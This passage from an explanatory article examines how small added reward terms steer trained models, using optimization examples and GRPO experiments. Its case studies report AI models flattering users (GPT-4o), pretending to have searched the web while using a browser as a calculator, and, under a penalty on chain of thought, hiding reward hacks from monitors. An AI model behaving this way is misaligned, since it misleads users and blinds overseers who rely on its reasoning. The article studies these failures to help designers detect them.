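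The best evidence that the content of UID-Conj matters comes from a separate experiment without group normalization. Gwak and Ritter collected correct responses and trained the model to imitate them, giving more weight to those with high scores. This beat weighting them all equally by 1.93 points, with an interval from 0.44 to 3.44. When they counted every question equally instead of every benchmark, the gain fell to 0.98 points and the interval again included zero.

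UID-Conj is also not an obvious measure of good reasoning. When another language model rated correct responses from Qwen3-1.7B, it scored the response with the highest UID-Conj below a randomly chosen one more often than above it, by 7.7 percentage points. It scored the response with the highest confidence above a randomly chosen one more often than below it, by 13.2 points.

### Training on random rewards

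Training a model on purely random rewards can raise its test scores. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained on correct rewards. Models from some other families, such as Llama, gained little or nothing.

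Normalization gives random rewards full-sized advantages, but that alone can't explain the gain. A random reward is as likely to count for a response as against it, so the effects should cancel on average. Shao and colleagues attributed the gain to clipping, which treats common and rare tokens differently. With a limit of 20 percent, a token's probability could rise from 0.9 to 1.08 before clipping took effect. Since no probability can exceed 1, clipping limits only decreases for that token. For a token with a probability of 0.02, clipping limits both increases and decreases, at 0.024 and 0.016. On balance, random rewards therefore make the model's most common behaviors more common. When the researchers disabled clipping, the gain disappeared.

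One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math is writing code as part of its reasoning, which correlates with higher accuracy. During training on uninformative rewards, the share of responses that included code in their reasoning rose from 65 percent to over 90 percent.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for the gains from random rewards. It reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could often complete MATH-500 problems word for word from the first part of the text, which suggests that the problems were in its training data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards may therefore have helped the model retrieve answers it had already seen. *Exploration v.s. Exploitation* (2025) supports the claim that clipping makes the model more predictable under random rewards, but finds that this alone doesn't improve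 performance. It also argues that random rewards can sometimes help even when the model hasn't memorized the answers.

Gwak and Ritter's experiment avoids the memorization problem because the 2026 AIME took place after Qwen3 was released. In their experiment, adding random scores raised the four-benchmark average by only about half a point. But the random scores were a small addition to a meaningful reward, so the result isn't directly comparable to that of an experiment that replaced the reward with random scores.

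### Ties become more common as the model improves

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and its responses are independent, the chance that all G responses in a group are correct or all are wrong is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

| Chance of a correct answer | Uniform groups, with eight responses |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 70% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

The formula is symmetrical, so very hard questions also produce uniform groups, in which every answer is wrong. As training goes on, more questions become easy, and the responses to each one all get the same main reward.

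In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics problems. During training, the share of responses with an advantage of zero, because the responses in their group were all right or all wrong, rose from about 40 percent to 69 percent. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, peaked at 46.3 percent after 750 training steps and fell to 43.0 percent by step 1,090.

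An auxiliary term fills this gap, whatever it measures. GRPO scales the advantages so that their squares add up to the same total in every group of a given size. A small auxiliary term applied to all responses would supply about 40 percent of that total at the start of such a run and 69 percent at the end, with no change in its coefficient. These figures assume the term doesn't affect how often groups are uniform. A designer who tested the term early in training, on a model that still made many mistakes, would underestimate its later influence.

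### Illusory advantage in image generators

Developers also train image generators with GRPO, usually scoring the images with a reward model, a network that predicts how much people will like an image. Images made from the same prompt often look alike and get nearly the same score. Normalization can turn these tiny differences into large advantages, an effect that Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO*.

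*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two groups of four images, one scored 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 and the other 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. Both groups get advantages of −1.342, −0.447, 0.447 and 1.342, although the differences in the second group could easily be noise.

The reward model's biases work like a tie-breaking term here, even though nobody added one. If it scores strong colors slightly higher, that bias can determine which of several equally good images training favors. Wang and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev separately with two reward models, HPSv2 and UnifiedReward. With HPSv2, scores kept rising while the images became badly oversaturated from about step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images gradually turned unnaturally dark. HPSv2's scores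 were closer together than UnifiedReward's, which fits the explanation, but the two reward models also differ in other ways.

Reward normalization is a problem for tightly clustered groups because it makes their updates just as large as those for groups with real differences in quality. The updates aren't larger than usual, because the differences between the rewards shrink along with σ, the group's standard deviation. Wang and colleagues say that the strength of an update is proportional to 1/σ, but that is only true if those differences stay fixed.

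To fix this, they compare the images in pairs and use each image's win rate as its reward. The table shows how well each version followed its prompts on their own benchmark.

| Reward used in training | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No training | 61.30 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 |
| Win rates calculated from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 |
| Win rates from a model that compares pairs | 69.46 |

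Converting the same scores into win rates added 0.7 points and substantially reduced the darkening. Using a different model to compare the images directly added another 5.1 points, so most of the improvement came from changing the judge.

Wang and colleagues also credit the wider spread of win rates, but normalization removes that difference in spread. Any four images with different scores, however close, have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which again normalize to −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Win rates may instead help by limiting the effect of outliers. In a group of eight, one standout image can have an advantage of up to 2.65 with raw scores, but only 1.53 with win rates from a strict ranking.

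### Removing the division

A more direct test is to keep the reward and stop dividing by the standard deviation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. A reward model scored each response's quality. In two of the three versions, the researchers multiplied that score by a measure of how much the response differed from the others in its group, either in wording or in meaning.

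In each cell of the table, the first number is the result with division and the second is the result without it. The win rates come from AlpacaEval, which corrects for length, and from the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard. The last column shows how many responses to the same prompt had different meanings.

| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | Different responses |
|---|---|---|---|
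| Quality only | 48.7% → 52.6% | 61.1% → 68.1% | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality × different wording | 48.5% → 53.8% | 65.3% → 71.9% | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning | 51.6% → 55.2% | 69.7% → 68.8% | 3.35 → 5.49 |

Removing the division helped in eight of the nine comparisons, and the one decline was well within the margin of error. Li and colleagues explain this by treating each reward as the response's true quality plus noise. If the responses are about equally good, most of the variation in reward is noise, and normalization enlarges it to the same size as a real difference in quality. This problem doesn't arise when the rewards are reliable. Removing the division made little difference with right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics.

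That last result doesn't show that the division is safe for mathematics tasks once a designer adds a small term. When a group's rewards are all 0 or all 1, the division has no differences to enlarge. Adding a small auxiliary term creates the kind of tightly clustered rewards that caused trouble elsewhere.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, made a similar comparison for writing and instruction-following tasks, where rewards range from 0 to 1. They point out that under standard normalization, a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 gets about the same advantages as one with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. They subtracted each group's average as usual, but multiplied the result by 6 instead of dividing it by the group's standard deviation. In a diagnostic run with one model, this version improved faster than the standard one and reached a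 higher peak. The change affected the typical size of the updates as well as their relative size across groups, so removing the division may not account for the whole difference.

### Remedies and their costs

The next table shows the effect of several remedies on the two groups of four from the first example. It lists the largest advantage in the all-correct group, where only the tie-breaking term matters, and the approximate advantage of a correct answer in the mixed group.

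| Method | All-correct group | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| Subtract the average only | 0.0015 | 0.50 |
| Drop uniform groups | none | 1.00 |
| Divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch | 0.004 | 1.41 |
| Normalize separately, then weight the auxiliary part by 0.001 | 0.0013 | 1.00 |

The simplest change is to subtract the average without dividing, which lets the coefficient control the small term's influence again. But Sun and colleagues note that the size of the updates then depends on the scale of the rewards. Large rewards can make training unstable, and small ones can make it slow. The fixed multiplier of 6 that Weng and colleagues used is equivalent to dividing every group by about 0.17, so a designer who changes the reward may need to choose a new multiplier.

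This remedy slows the drift towards whatever the auxiliary term favors, but doesn't reverse it. In an all-correct group, only the KL penalty limits the drift. If training continued until the reward and the penalty balanced, a reward difference of d between two correct responses would multiply the odds of choosing the better-scoring one by e^(d/β), where β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. Gwak and Ritter, and Weng and colleagues, both set β to 0.001. At that value, without a multiplier, a difference of 0.003 would multiply the odds by about 20. Training usually stops well before this point, but for a tie-breaking term to have little effect in the long run, its coefficient has to be small compared with β, not just compared with 1.

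Dropping uniform groups removes nearly all of the term's influence. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, discards questions for which the model's sampled answers are all right or all wrong, and samples more until the batch is full. If the designer has added an auxiliary term, the program must check for uniformity before adding it, because afterwards the rewards differ. Filling a batch takes about 1.7 times as many groups if 40 percent of them are uniform, and about 3.2 times as many if 69 percent are. Sun and colleagues also suggest filtering out prompts whose rewards vary little, which would extend the idea to near ties, but they didn't test it.

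Batch-level scaling subtracts each group's average but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which mixed groups keep large. This avoids the sensitivity to reward scale but makes the term's influence depend on the rest of the batch. If only one group in a hundred were mixed, the largest advantage in the all-correct group would be about 0.03, and if none were mixed, it could return to 1.34.

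Sun and colleagues combined batch-level scaling with a formula that raises each difference from the average to a power above 1, which shrinks small differences relative to large ones. On GenEval, which checks whether images contain the right objects, FLUX.1-dev scored 0.66 before training, 0.54 after standard training and 0.67 with their method. With long prompts on another benchmark, their method scored higher than standard training (68.32 versus 65.72) but lower than the model before training (69.22). These results don't show how much of the benefit came from the batch-level scaling.

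Tan and colleagues deliberately normalize within a group whose right-or-wrong rewards are all the same. A judge model rates the reasoning in each correct response as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the program normalizes these ratings among the correct responses only. It separately normalizes the right-or-wrong rewards over the whole group, then adds the two advantages. Accuracy on OlympiadBench reached 51.3 percent, compared with 46.3 percent for the right-or-wrong reward alone and 46.7 percent when the two rewards were multiplied before a single normalization. Across five models and six benchmarks, separate normalization did better than the right-or-wrong reward in 28 of 30 comparisons. Amplifying an auxiliary signal can therefore be useful if it measures something the designer wants, though this method requires the judge model to rate every correct response.

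Tan and colleagues add the two advantages without weights, so the reasoning rating does much more than break ties. In a group of eight, a correct response always gets a higher total than a wrong one, but in larger groups it may not. Suppose 11 of 16 responses are correct, and the judge rates the reasoning 1 in ten of them and 0.5 in the other, which has minor flaws. That response gets 0.67 for being correct and −3.16 for its reasoning, a total of −2.49. The wrong responses each get −1.48, so training would push harder against the correct response with minor flaws than against a wrong one.

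Multiplying the reasoning advantage by a weight below 0.68 would prevent this in any group of 16. The program has to apply the weight after normalizing, because normalization would cancel a weight on the raw ratings. A designer who wants only a tie-breaker can use a much smaller weight, such as the 0.001 in the table. That weight has the same effect on every group with at least two different ratings among its correct responses. However, normalization also discards how far apart the ratings were, so a trivial difference in reasoning counts as much as a large one.

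## Added reward terms in deployed language models

Companies that sell language models rarely report the coefficients on their reward terms, as researchers usually do when they publish training experiments. OpenAI and Google have each explained how an added reward or penalty changed a model's behavior. Without the coefficients, such accounts can show that the added term changed the behavior, but not that the term was small. They can still help distinguish a tie-break from a trade-off if they say whether the change in behavior affected the main reward, meaning whatever the company was already rewarding.

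### User ratings and flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. One ChatGPT update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but ratings can also favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new signal and the update's other changes, including some involving memory and fresher data, together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

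The primary signal therefore discouraged flattery, and the update reduced that signal's influence. This makes the case a trade-off rather than a tie-break, though OpenAI never meant to give up candor for better ratings.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.10 higher than a flattering one, and three added signals each score the flattering answer 0.04 higher. With one or two of these signals, the candid answer still has the higher total, but with all three, the flattering answer's total is 0.02 higher. The gap condition has to hold for the sum of the added terms, so a designer who checks them one at a time can miss a violation.

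OpenAI's offline tests of the combined model covered areas such as math, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. But none of the tests it required before a launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial was a poor check on the new reward because its measures included the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to please raters would do well on both the reward and the trial.

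Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of positive results from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, let concerns about behavior block a launch even when other measures look good, and give more weight to expert testers' judgment. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

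Restoring the old model removed all the changes at once, so it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had also seen cases where the memory feature made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

### A browser used as a calculator

A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, learned to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, a habit the company's staff called "Calculator Hacking". In a passage quoted by a forum user named Jayjader, OpenAI blames a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the model's web tool. The habit accounted for most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behavior at deployment.

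Whether the bonus for using the browser was a tie-breaker depends on what the rest of the reward measured. A reward that scores only the final answer gives a correct sum the same score whether it was done in the browser or elsewhere, so any bonus for using the browser would break the tie. But a reward that also counted honesty would score the two differently, because pretending to have searched misleads the user.

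OpenAI's tests detected this habit, a kind of deception that was new in GPT-5.1, even though the tests used material from real conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.

### Goblins and gremlins

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to examine its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked colleagues to check for those too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but the habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again.

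"Nerdy", one of the optional personalities ChatGPT users could select, accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions. Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as ChatGPT's other responses.

The instructions for this personality asked for playful language, which explained part of the pattern. To explain the rest, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training responses that contained creature words with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward that stood out was one OpenAI had added to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, it tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher.

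This is the closest of these cases to a true tie-break. An explanation can compare a software bug to a goblin or to a leaky pipe and be equally correct, so a reward for good answers leaves the choice almost entirely open. OpenAI noticed no collapse in test scores and no spike in its training measurements, as one would expect if the change barely affected the reward for good answers. The designers wanted playfulness and nobody had asked for creatures, but the reward happened to give higher scores to playful answers with goblins in them, much as an image reward model can happen to give higher scores to images with strong colors.

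However, the added reward was probably not small. OpenAI writes that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures". OpenAI doesn't say whether its training normalizes rewards within groups, as GRPO does. If so, a much weaker preference could have had a similar effect among equally good answers.

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. Yet during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in responses written without those instructions. OpenAI thinks the habit spread from one setting to the other, and that a feedback loop can then strengthen it:

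1. The reward favors playful responses, some of which mention goblins.
2. The model mentions goblins more often in the responses it writes during training.
3. OpenAI reuses some of those responses as examples for a later stage of training, in which the model learns to imitate them.
4. The model becomes even more likely to mention goblins.

OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data it had used to train GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

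Because of this loop, deleting the reward doesn't necessarily undo its effect. A language model may keep learning the choice the reward favored from examples that an earlier model wrote. With a linear program, by contrast, the designer can remove a tie-breaking term and solve the problem again to get a solution the term hasn't influenced.

In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward from training and filtered out training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to adding an instruction that discouraged mentioning these creatures.

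The evidence for OpenAI's explanation is good but indirect. Responses that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and may have scored higher for that reason. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 when OpenAI retired Nerdy, but retiring it also removed the instructions to use playful language. OpenAI doesn't report training a second model without the Nerdy reward, which would have been a more direct test.

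### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it for signs of misbehavior, such as plans for a reward hack, which earns a high score without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacks to the model's reasoning.

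A model can avoid a penalty for mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning either by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it. Suppose a programming task earns a reward of 1 if the model's code passes a set of tests, and the penalty is 0.2. An honest attempt passes 40 percent of the time, and a shortcut always passes.

| What the model does | Average main reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
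| Makes an honest attempt | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Takes the shortcut and discusses it | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The main reward is the same in the last two rows, so even a penalty of 0.000001 would make the silent shortcut the best choice. A larger penalty wouldn't change that. At 0.7, an honest attempt would beat the openly discussed shortcut, 0.4 to 0.3, but the silent shortcut would still score 1.

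A penalty for shortcuts is normally a trade-off term, because the developer wants the model to give up points it could earn by cheating. When the penalty depends on what the model writes, it also breaks the tie between admitting a shortcut and hiding it.

The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted on the forum LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google analyzed a small existing run that was not part of any production model. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26 percent, while hacking-related terms became 61 percent less frequent. Anyone monitoring only the terms would have thought that reward hacking had fallen by more than half. The share of hacks that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

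Open discussion of hacks also declined less than the fall in hacking-related terms suggests. Out of every 100 hacks at the start, the model mentioned about 89 and left out 11. If the number of hacks grew in line with the signs of hacking, those 100 became 126, of which the model mentioned about 80 and left out 46. Unmentioned hacks would then have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. The model may also have used vaguer language for the hacks it still mentioned.

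Google compared this with a similar run done after it stopped exposing the model's reasoning to the reward. Without the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is the best evidence in any of these cases that the main reward gave the model almost no incentive either to mention hacking or to leave it out. The comparison only covers what the model wrote, so it doesn't show that the penalty made the model hack more. Dragan and Popa cite the penalized run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

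Other developers have made similar mistakes, including with models they released. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses an error in the training of Anthropic's Claude Mythos that exposed about 8 percent of the chains of thought to the reward. The same error affected two other Claude models and went unnoticed for a long time.

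OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, it reports no clear reduction in how well the reasoning reveals misbehavior, but it can't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an outside group, mostly agrees with this analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

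These results are compatible with Google's. The table of rewards shows which behavior scores best, but training may stop before a model fully adopts it. A model also has less incentive to hide shortcuts when its reasoning is scored only occasionally, or for something other than shortcuts. Cheng notes that Google's models can control what they write in their reasoning better than OpenAI's can, which may make it easier for them to leave out a shortcut. OpenAI still expects that enough training pressure on the reasoning would make it less revealing.

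## How to tell whether a small term is driving the outcome

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for playfulness only after it had spread through several models. Designers can test for this kind of influence earlier, using methods that range from a few extra runs of a solver to retraining a model.

A small term drives the outcome if removing, reversing or replacing it would change the optimizer's choice but not the value reached on the main objective. If that value changes too, the optimizer is trading off the main objective against the small term.

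A term affects the choice through the differences in score it creates between options, so its share of the total score doesn't show whether it is driving the outcome. At (10, 0) in the two-machine problem, the term 0.001x contributes 0.01 to a total of 10.01, or about 0.1 percent, but it accounts for the whole difference in score between (10, 0) and (0, 10). Adding a million to the main objective would cut the term's share to about one part in a hundred million without changing the choice. Conversely, a living reward can make up most of an agent's total and still have no effect if every run lasts equally long.

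### How much freedom the main objective leaves

A term can only break ties where there are ties to break, so the first test measures how far each feature of the solution can vary without hurting the main objective. Biologists have a standard method for this. Mahadevan and Schilling (2003), in *The effects of alternate optimal solutions in constraint-based genome-scale metabolic models*, used it to study how far each reaction rate can vary in flux balance analysis. A reaction's rate is also called its flux, and the method is known as flux variability analysis. The steps below follow Fleming, in *Flux Balance Analysis*, a tutorial:

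1. As in two-stage solving, find the best value of the main objective and hold it there, or close to it.
2. Make the feature of interest the new objective. Minimize it, then maximize it.
3. Repeat the second step for every other feature.

In the two-machine problem, x can range from 0 to 10 while x + y stays at 10, so the main objective does not determine the split.

To find how far the choice can move across n features, the method solves 1 + 2n optimization problems, as UW-Madison's *Alternate Solutions* (2008) notes. If the original problem and the features are linear, each of these is an ordinary linear program. Gudmundsson and Thiele (2010), in *Computationally efficient flux variability analysis*, report software that analyzes networks of thousands of reactions within seconds. It can be much harder to find how far the best value can move. Hladík (2023), in *Linear programming sensitivity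 measured by the optimal value worst-case analysis*, proves that for degenerate problems it is NP-hard to compute how fast small errors in the data could worsen that value, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases.

In *Escher-FBA*, Rowe, Palsson and King (2018) use a small model of the bacterium *E. coli* growing on glucose. The maximum growth rate is 0.874 per hour. They hold growth at 0.870, about 0.5 percent lower, and then minimize and maximize the rate of one reaction at a time. A step in glycolysis, the main pathway for breaking down glucose, can run only between 15.44 and 16.68 units. A step in a side route called the glyoxylate shunt can run anywhere from 0 to 2.64. An auxiliary term could therefore switch the side route on or off with almost no loss of growth, but no term could change the glycolysis step by more than about 8 percent at that growth rate.

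The minimum can be as informative as the range. Rowe and colleagues also compared two designs for making *E. coli* produce the chemical 1-propanol. They held production at 99 percent of its maximum and minimized the use of another pathway. One design needed none of that pathway, but the other still needed a substantial amount, so in that design the main objective forces the pathway's use and no tie-break is involved.

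The result depends on how much loss the first step allows. In the near tie between the machines, where the main objective is x + 1.0005y, the only optimal point is (0, 10).

| Loss allowed on the main objective | Range of x |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 only |
| 0.00001 | 0 to 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0 to 2 |
| 0.005 or more | 0 to 10 |

A sensible allowance for testing a particular term is its coefficient λ times its range, because including the term never lowers the main objective by more than that. For 0.001x the allowance is 0.01 and x can vary freely, while for 0.000001x it is 0.00001 and x can barely move.

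Biologists often allow a much larger drop in the objective. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction and Analysis of the Pseudomonas putida KT2440 Metabolic Network* lets it fall to 90 percent of its best value, because real cells often don't perform optimally. *Modeling tissue-specific Drosophila metabolism identifies high sugar diet-induced metabolic dysregulation in muscle* does the same, and cautions that the resulting ranges measure what is feasible, not statistical uncertainty. This tolerance suits a study of what cells might do, but it would be far too loose for testing a tie-breaking term, because the term could never cause most of the allowed options to be chosen.

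Range analysis covers one feature at a time. For example, each machine can run for 0 to 10 hours, but they can't both run for 10. The analysis also covers only the features that someone thought to list, and no one would have thought to list goblins. Most importantly, a wide range shows that something other than the main objective determined the choice, but doesn't identify what it was. It could be the auxiliary term, the solver or a random seed.

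Even so, a wide range can make later calculations that use the solution unreliable. Mahadevan and Schilling examined a method that predicts a mutant's growth by finding the rates closest to those of the original cell. The prediction can depend on which of the original cell's equally good solutions the modeler happened to start from.

No solver can list every response that would earn a language model the same main reward. A rough substitute is to ask the model for a very short answer and a very long one, and check whether both earn the full main reward. If they do, the main reward doesn't determine length. Failing the check doesn't prove the opposite, because a better search might have found a short and a long answer that both earned it.

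### Removing, reversing and rescaling the term

To find out whether the small term determines the outcome when the main objective leaves more than one option, you can change the term and solve again. The table shows the results for three versions of the two-machine problem.

| Main objective | With 0.001x added | Term removed | Sign flipped | With 0.000001x added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | (10, 0) | anywhere on the edge | (0, 10) | (10, 0) |
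| x + 1.0005y | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (0, 10) | (0, 10) |
| x + 2y | (0, 10) | (0, 10) | (0, 10) | (0, 10) |

In the first row, the choice stays the same when the coefficient is cut a thousandfold but flips when its sign is reversed, so the term is deciding the outcome by breaking a tie. In the second row, the choice depends on the coefficient's size, so the term is overriding the main objective. In the third, the term makes no difference.

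Removing the term is the most obvious of these tests and the easiest to misread, because whatever breaks the tie instead may break it the same way. For example, a simplex solver whose pivot rule tries x first will return (10, 0) with or without 0.001x, which makes the term look irrelevant. Flipping the term's sign reveals its effect, because the solver then returns a different solution.

Terms can also hide each other's influence. If one term adds 0.001x and another adds 0.002x, removing either one or reversing the sign of the smaller one doesn't change the agent's behavior, because the total still rewards a higher x. The designer therefore has to test removing the terms together as well as separately. Testing every combination of five terms takes 32 runs. OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o partly because it had tested the changes one at a time.

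Rescaling stops being informative when the coefficient is too small, because a solver can ignore a cost below its tolerance, as the energy models did. A behavior that disappears when the coefficient is cut may therefore still have come from the small term breaking an exact tie. It helps to cut the coefficient in steps and tighten the tolerance along the way. In language-model training with group-normalized advantages, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the coefficient in groups where all the answers are right, so a behavior that survives the cut may be due to the normalization. Repeating the run without that division would test this.

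Replacing the small term with a variant shows which of its properties matter. For example, the squeezed kidney weights kept the order of the original weights but changed the spacing between them, which tested whether the spacing mattered.

With a trained agent, each cell of the table requires a training run, and the result depends partly on chance. DDPG sometimes learned to always move right, though nothing in its task favored that direction. If the random seed alone chose between two behaviors with equal odds, two runs that gave the small term opposite signs would show the predicted flip a quarter of the time. Three such pairs would all show it only one time in 64. However, running three seeds for each of the table's four conditions takes 12 training runs, which few developers would pay for with a large model. They can use a smaller model or shorter runs, but may then miss an influence that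 appears only as ties become more common.

A fair removal test starts from a copy of the model saved before the term was added, and leaves out any training data written by models trained with the term. Removing the term from the finished model and continuing training takes less compute, but this test is biased towards finding no influence. The main objective scores the tied options equally, so further training does not undo the behavior the term produced. If only the finished model is available, reversing the term is more informative than removing it, because the reversed term rewards different behavior.

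### Shuffling the scores

Removing a tie-breaking term from group-normalized training also removes the whole update in groups where every answer is correct. If models trained with and without the term differ, the difference could come from what the term's scores measured or from the extra updates.

The permutation control separates these explanations. For each prompt, the program calculates the auxiliary scores as usual, then shuffles them among the responses with the same main reward. The distribution of scores stays the same, but the scores no longer reflect the responses they are assigned to. In the earlier group of four correct answers, the set of advantages would stay the same, but each response would be equally likely to get any of them.

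| Result of training | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Behavior appears with real scores, not with shuffled ones | The content of the scores drives it |
| Behavior appears with both | The extra updates drive it, whatever the scores measure |
| Behavior appears with both and also without the term | The main reward or something else drives it |

The shuffle has to move scores only among equally correct responses. Moving them between right and wrong answers would also change how much the term helps or hinders the main reward. The program should draw a new shuffle each time a prompt comes up, because a fixed one could match a real feature by accident.

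Gwak and Ritter used related controls outside group-normalized training. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-1.7B to prefer the correct response with the highest UID-Conj score over the correct response with the lowest. In the control, they picked two correct responses at random and randomly labeled one as preferred. Training on the score-based preferences did better by 1.25 percentage points on average. However, the control changed both the labels and the pairs, and random pairs usually differ less than the highest- and lowest-scoring responses do. Keeping the same pairs and randomizing only the labels would have isolated the effect of preferring higher scores.

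The experiment on imitating correct responses made a more closely matched comparison. The weighted and unweighted versions used the same responses, and the weights were scaled to average 1 for each question, so each question had the same total weight in both versions.

Shuffling scores among answers doesn't show which aspect of a score matters. If confident answers also tend to be short, shuffling the confidence scores breaks their link to both confidence and length. The designer could instead shuffle scores only among answers of similar length. Length would then still predict the score, so any effect that disappeared would have to come from something other than length.

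### Where the variance comes from

The cheapest test uses numbers that the training program already has. For each group, it can record how much of the variation in reward comes from each term. If R is the total reward, a term's share is

covariance of the term with R / variance of R

with both calculated within the group. The shares of all the terms add up to 1.

In the group of four correct answers, the auxiliary term's share is 100 percent. In the group with two wrong answers, the share is −0.1 percent. It is negative because the wrong answers happened to get slightly higher added amounts. The two shares average about 50 percent.

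Pooling the two groups' variances before dividing would give −0.1 percent, because the mixed group's variance is 200,000 times the other group's. That figure would be misleading, since normalization gives both groups updates of the same size. Averaging the two groups' shares is therefore the right method with group-normalized advantages. If the program doesn't divide by the standard deviation, a group with little variance has little influence, and pooling is the right method.

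The program should also log the share of groups in which every response gets the same main reward, because only the auxiliary terms can favor one response over another in these groups. It should log this share throughout training, since the share can rise, as it did in Tan and colleagues' run.

If the main reward comes from a reward model, the responses in a group will almost never get exactly equal scores. Counting only exact ties would therefore make the main reward appear to separate responses in almost every group, even if the differences were noise. One remedy is to score the same responses with two slightly different versions of the reward model, and to count a group as tied if the two versions rank them differently.

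Variance shows where the updates come from, but not whether they push the model in a consistent direction. Random scores would also supply 100 percent of the variance in an all-correct group, but their effects would mostly cancel out across groups. The log is more useful if it also records whether a feature, such as length or a particular word, consistently goes with higher advantages across groups. OpenAI's audit of creature words did roughly this, but after the fact. The log still doesn't include effects that occur after the advantages are calculated, such as clipping, and it can't be used to find a habit that came from an earlier model's training data.

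A low share in every group is good evidence that the term isn't currently driving the outcome, but a high share is a reason to do a run with the term shuffled or reversed.

### What to do about a term in control

If a small term determines the outcome, the designer can keep it and disclose its effect. This works best when someone would publicly defend the reason for the preference, as with a modest charge for wear on equipment. If the main objective must not suffer, two-stage solving can apply the preference without a coefficient. People may disagree about the reason, though, as they did about whether age should count in kidney exchange.

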